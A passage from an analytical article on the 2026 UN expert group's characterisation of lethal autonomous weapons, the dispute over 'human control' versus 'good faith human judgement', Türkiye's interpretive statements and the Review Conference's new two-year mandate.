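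An inspector with access to the software can test a weapon's capabilities, but the quality of a human's approval is harder to check from outside. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

### "Good faith human judgement and care"

In 2024, states that wanted to move nominal input out of the definition suggested dealing with it in the rules. The central rule in the draft before the March 2026 session called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* quoted it. The United States would not accept "human control" and, according to Varella, proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

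An operator can have complete control of a trigger and pay no attention to the target. The American phrase addresses that failure more directly than a requirement of control would, because it requires care. But it drops any requirement that the person be able to affect the outcome. A supervisor whose data link has failed may exercise excellent judgement and great care while the weapon carries on. "Good faith" is also a low standard for targeting, since the people who misclassified the school in Minab seem to have been sincere.

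Many delegations rejected the proposal as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. Opponents of "human control" argued that the term does not appear in existing IHL. Pakistan answered that states should ask whether a safeguard meets the challenges of this century, regardless of the wording of older treaties. Varella connects the American position with the US military's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company whose terms prohibited using its model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. The timing fits, but the legal objection alone may explain the American position.

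The adopted text kept the requirement of control. In the week after the adoption, in den Bosch presented the report to the committee preparing the review conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. Human Rights Watch counts this requirement among the positive parts of the outcome.

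In den Bosch and Türkiye both used the word order "control and human judgement". If the report does the same, a government could argue that only the judgement has to be human, and that a software limit on the search area provides the control. That argument would be strained. The July 2024 draft used much the same order, so the order was probably not a concession to Washington. The last stage of the bargaining was not public. On Thursday 3 September, in den Bosch sent the paragraphs on the role of the human to an informal evening meeting as a package, according to the United Nations transcript.

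Türkiye said it understood the adopted wording's references to control and human judgement to set no standard beyond existing IHL, and not to require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is reasonable, since a ban on any gap in control would rule out most guided missiles. The first is more important for token approval. If the requirement adds nothing to IHL, critics of the reflexive operator gain no argument beyond those they could already base on the duty to verify targets.

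### Measures that apply only inside the characterisation

Several practical measures in the drafts, including training, limits on engagements and safeguards against automation bias, would make human approval less of a formality.

Deactivation matters a great deal for the countdown gun. It helps less with the interlocked gun, whose operator can already prevent a strike by not pressing the button but has no reason to want to.

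States cut some of the most useful wording in the final days. Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. Explainability matters for approval because an operator who sees why the software labelled a shape a tank may notice that the reason is bad. Traceability would help investigators reconstruct what the operator saw. The ICRC had listed these qualities in August among the elements states had to keep. Armenia welcomed the safeguards on "reliability and bias" in Thursday's draft, but Human Rights Watch lists only reliability, not bias, among the deletions.

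The following week, in den Bosch described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He had introduced this wording on Thursday because, he said, it is difficult to ensure that someone actually understands. That is true, but the change moves the requirement from the operator to the weapon. A manual may be enough to show that the weapon can be understood, even if nobody in the crew has read it.

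The designer of a bad approval screen would also bear little responsibility. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, found that the framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. Human Rights Watch adds that references to design and development were also removed. On Thursday, in den Bosch had already removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept "shall" in it because the word implies a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. He suggested that the subject might return in later negotiations.

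More basically, the measures cover only LAWS, as in the earlier drafts. If the interlocked gun falls outside the characterisation, the September text does not oblige its owner to limit its engagements, guard against automation bias or meet the requirement of human judgement. If the gun falls inside, the requirement applies and a reflexive press would probably breach it. The rules against token approval therefore apply only to weapons that token approval has not already taken outside the characterisation.

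IHL still applies to the interlocked gun, and pressing by reflex would be hard to reconcile with the duty to verify the target. The operator loses the preventive limits and design measures that make verification possible. The loss is greater for a gun on a peacetime border, where IHL does not apply. Human Rights Watch says that the final text narrowed its scope from international law in general to IHL. The ICRC had warned in August that weapons of this kind could spread to law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

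### The record made on 4 September

After in den Bosch explained paragraph 25, which he called "a working characterization", he offered the floor, and only Türkiye took it. Türkiye had prepared its statement for the adoption, which had been postponed to the evening. In one sentence on paragraph 25, the Turkish delegate said that Türkiye understood it to be descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, as paragraph 25(c) provides.

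In the rest of its statement, Türkiye said that the elements create no new legal obligations and do not prejudge the nature of any later instrument. It read the word "must", which appears in several paragraphs, as reflecting duties that each state already has under its own treaties, and pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It did not accept that those paragraphs state customary law, which would bind states whatever treaties they have joined. It called the text a "technical reference" and opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

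In one of its understandings, Türkiye said that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation. Paragraph 36(d) apparently replaces a rule in the December draft that a weapon must not significantly change its mission parameters without a human. On the Turkish reading, one authorisation before launch can cover whatever the weapon later does within those parameters. That is sensible for a drone that changes course around a storm. But if "self-protection" includes firing at whatever threatens the drone, a person has authorised only a class of targets and the drone picks the individual ones. Under 25(a), that kind of input is not enough to take a weapon outside the definition.

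On Thursday, other delegations had made similar points about the status of the text, though more briefly. France reminded the group that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Portugal said that the group was neither codifying nor developing international law and could therefore be flexible. The United States wanted the text to distinguish clearly between statements of law and everything else.

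### What legal weight the paragraph has

The wording adopted on 4 September gave states no new legal duties. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, said that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text "defining" the weapons, which overstates what they did. They let an expert group adopt a working description by consensus, in a report that makes recommendations to a later conference. A government that used a weapon contrary to the group's report would break the law only if an existing rule already forbade that use.

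The paragraph still has some weight. It is the first description of these weapons that the United States, Russia, China and the campaigners' closest allies have all allowed to pass, and a defence ministry that adopts a much narrower one will have to explain why. If states later copy the paragraph into a protocol, the law of treaties permits lawyers to consult the drafting record where the words are ambiguous. In den Bosch's explanation of "specific group of targets" would then be useful, and what happened to the 2024 sentence would help a government that wants to keep the interlocked gun outside the description.

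*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" The reactions in the preparatory committee suggest that this is a fair question. Russia welcomed the report but said that states themselves should decide the forms and methods of human control, which would allow a state to decide that a click is enough. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but it wanted the remaining text to serve as the basis for negotiations. It warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle anything the final week had left open.

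### The Review Conference and the word "negotiate"

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. The group had recommended that the conference consider and endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and that it decide by consensus how the work should continue.

In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Anews. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. However, the conference decides by consensus, so a majority could not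 carry the proposal.

ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main obstacles and says that they objected mainly to a binding result. Yeni Şafak, which relied on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". It gives the replacement as "develop". The Los Angeles Times has "elaborate", the word that Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used in English. ABC Color still wrote that the countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, the description that the objecting states had refused.

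The new mandate gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. The group also has to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and a binding protocol is one of the options. The 2023 mandate required only "a set of elements of an instrument", so requiring the instrument itself is a real step. Nakamitsu said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", but acknowledged that the UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. In den Bosch had told Reuters in March that this deadline would realistically be missed.

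The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. In August, it had asked the group to add this ban, without success. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, told the Los Angeles Times that the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

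The characterisation is the obvious starting text for the new talks, but states can still reopen it. Paragraph 25(c) leaves room for future understandings, and the group's own recommendation left the result of later discussions open. It is less clear whether the conference formally endorsed the elements, but even an endorsement in the recommended terms would not have fixed the wording. Governments also have a motive to return to the paragraph because the instrument's legal nature is undecided. A state that tolerated a loose phrase in a non-binding report may read it quite differently once that phrase could determine which of its guns fall under a treaty.

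States that still worry about token approval could propose a third sentence for 25(a), providing that a person's approval of a target the system has selected does not by itself exclude the system. It would follow the form of the existing inclusion sentence without needing the word "nominal". The exclusion sentence could still apply where an operator had really determined the target. The definition would then cover the interlocked gun and many weapons that armies now describe as having a human in the loop. Any one of the 128 parties could block the proposal.
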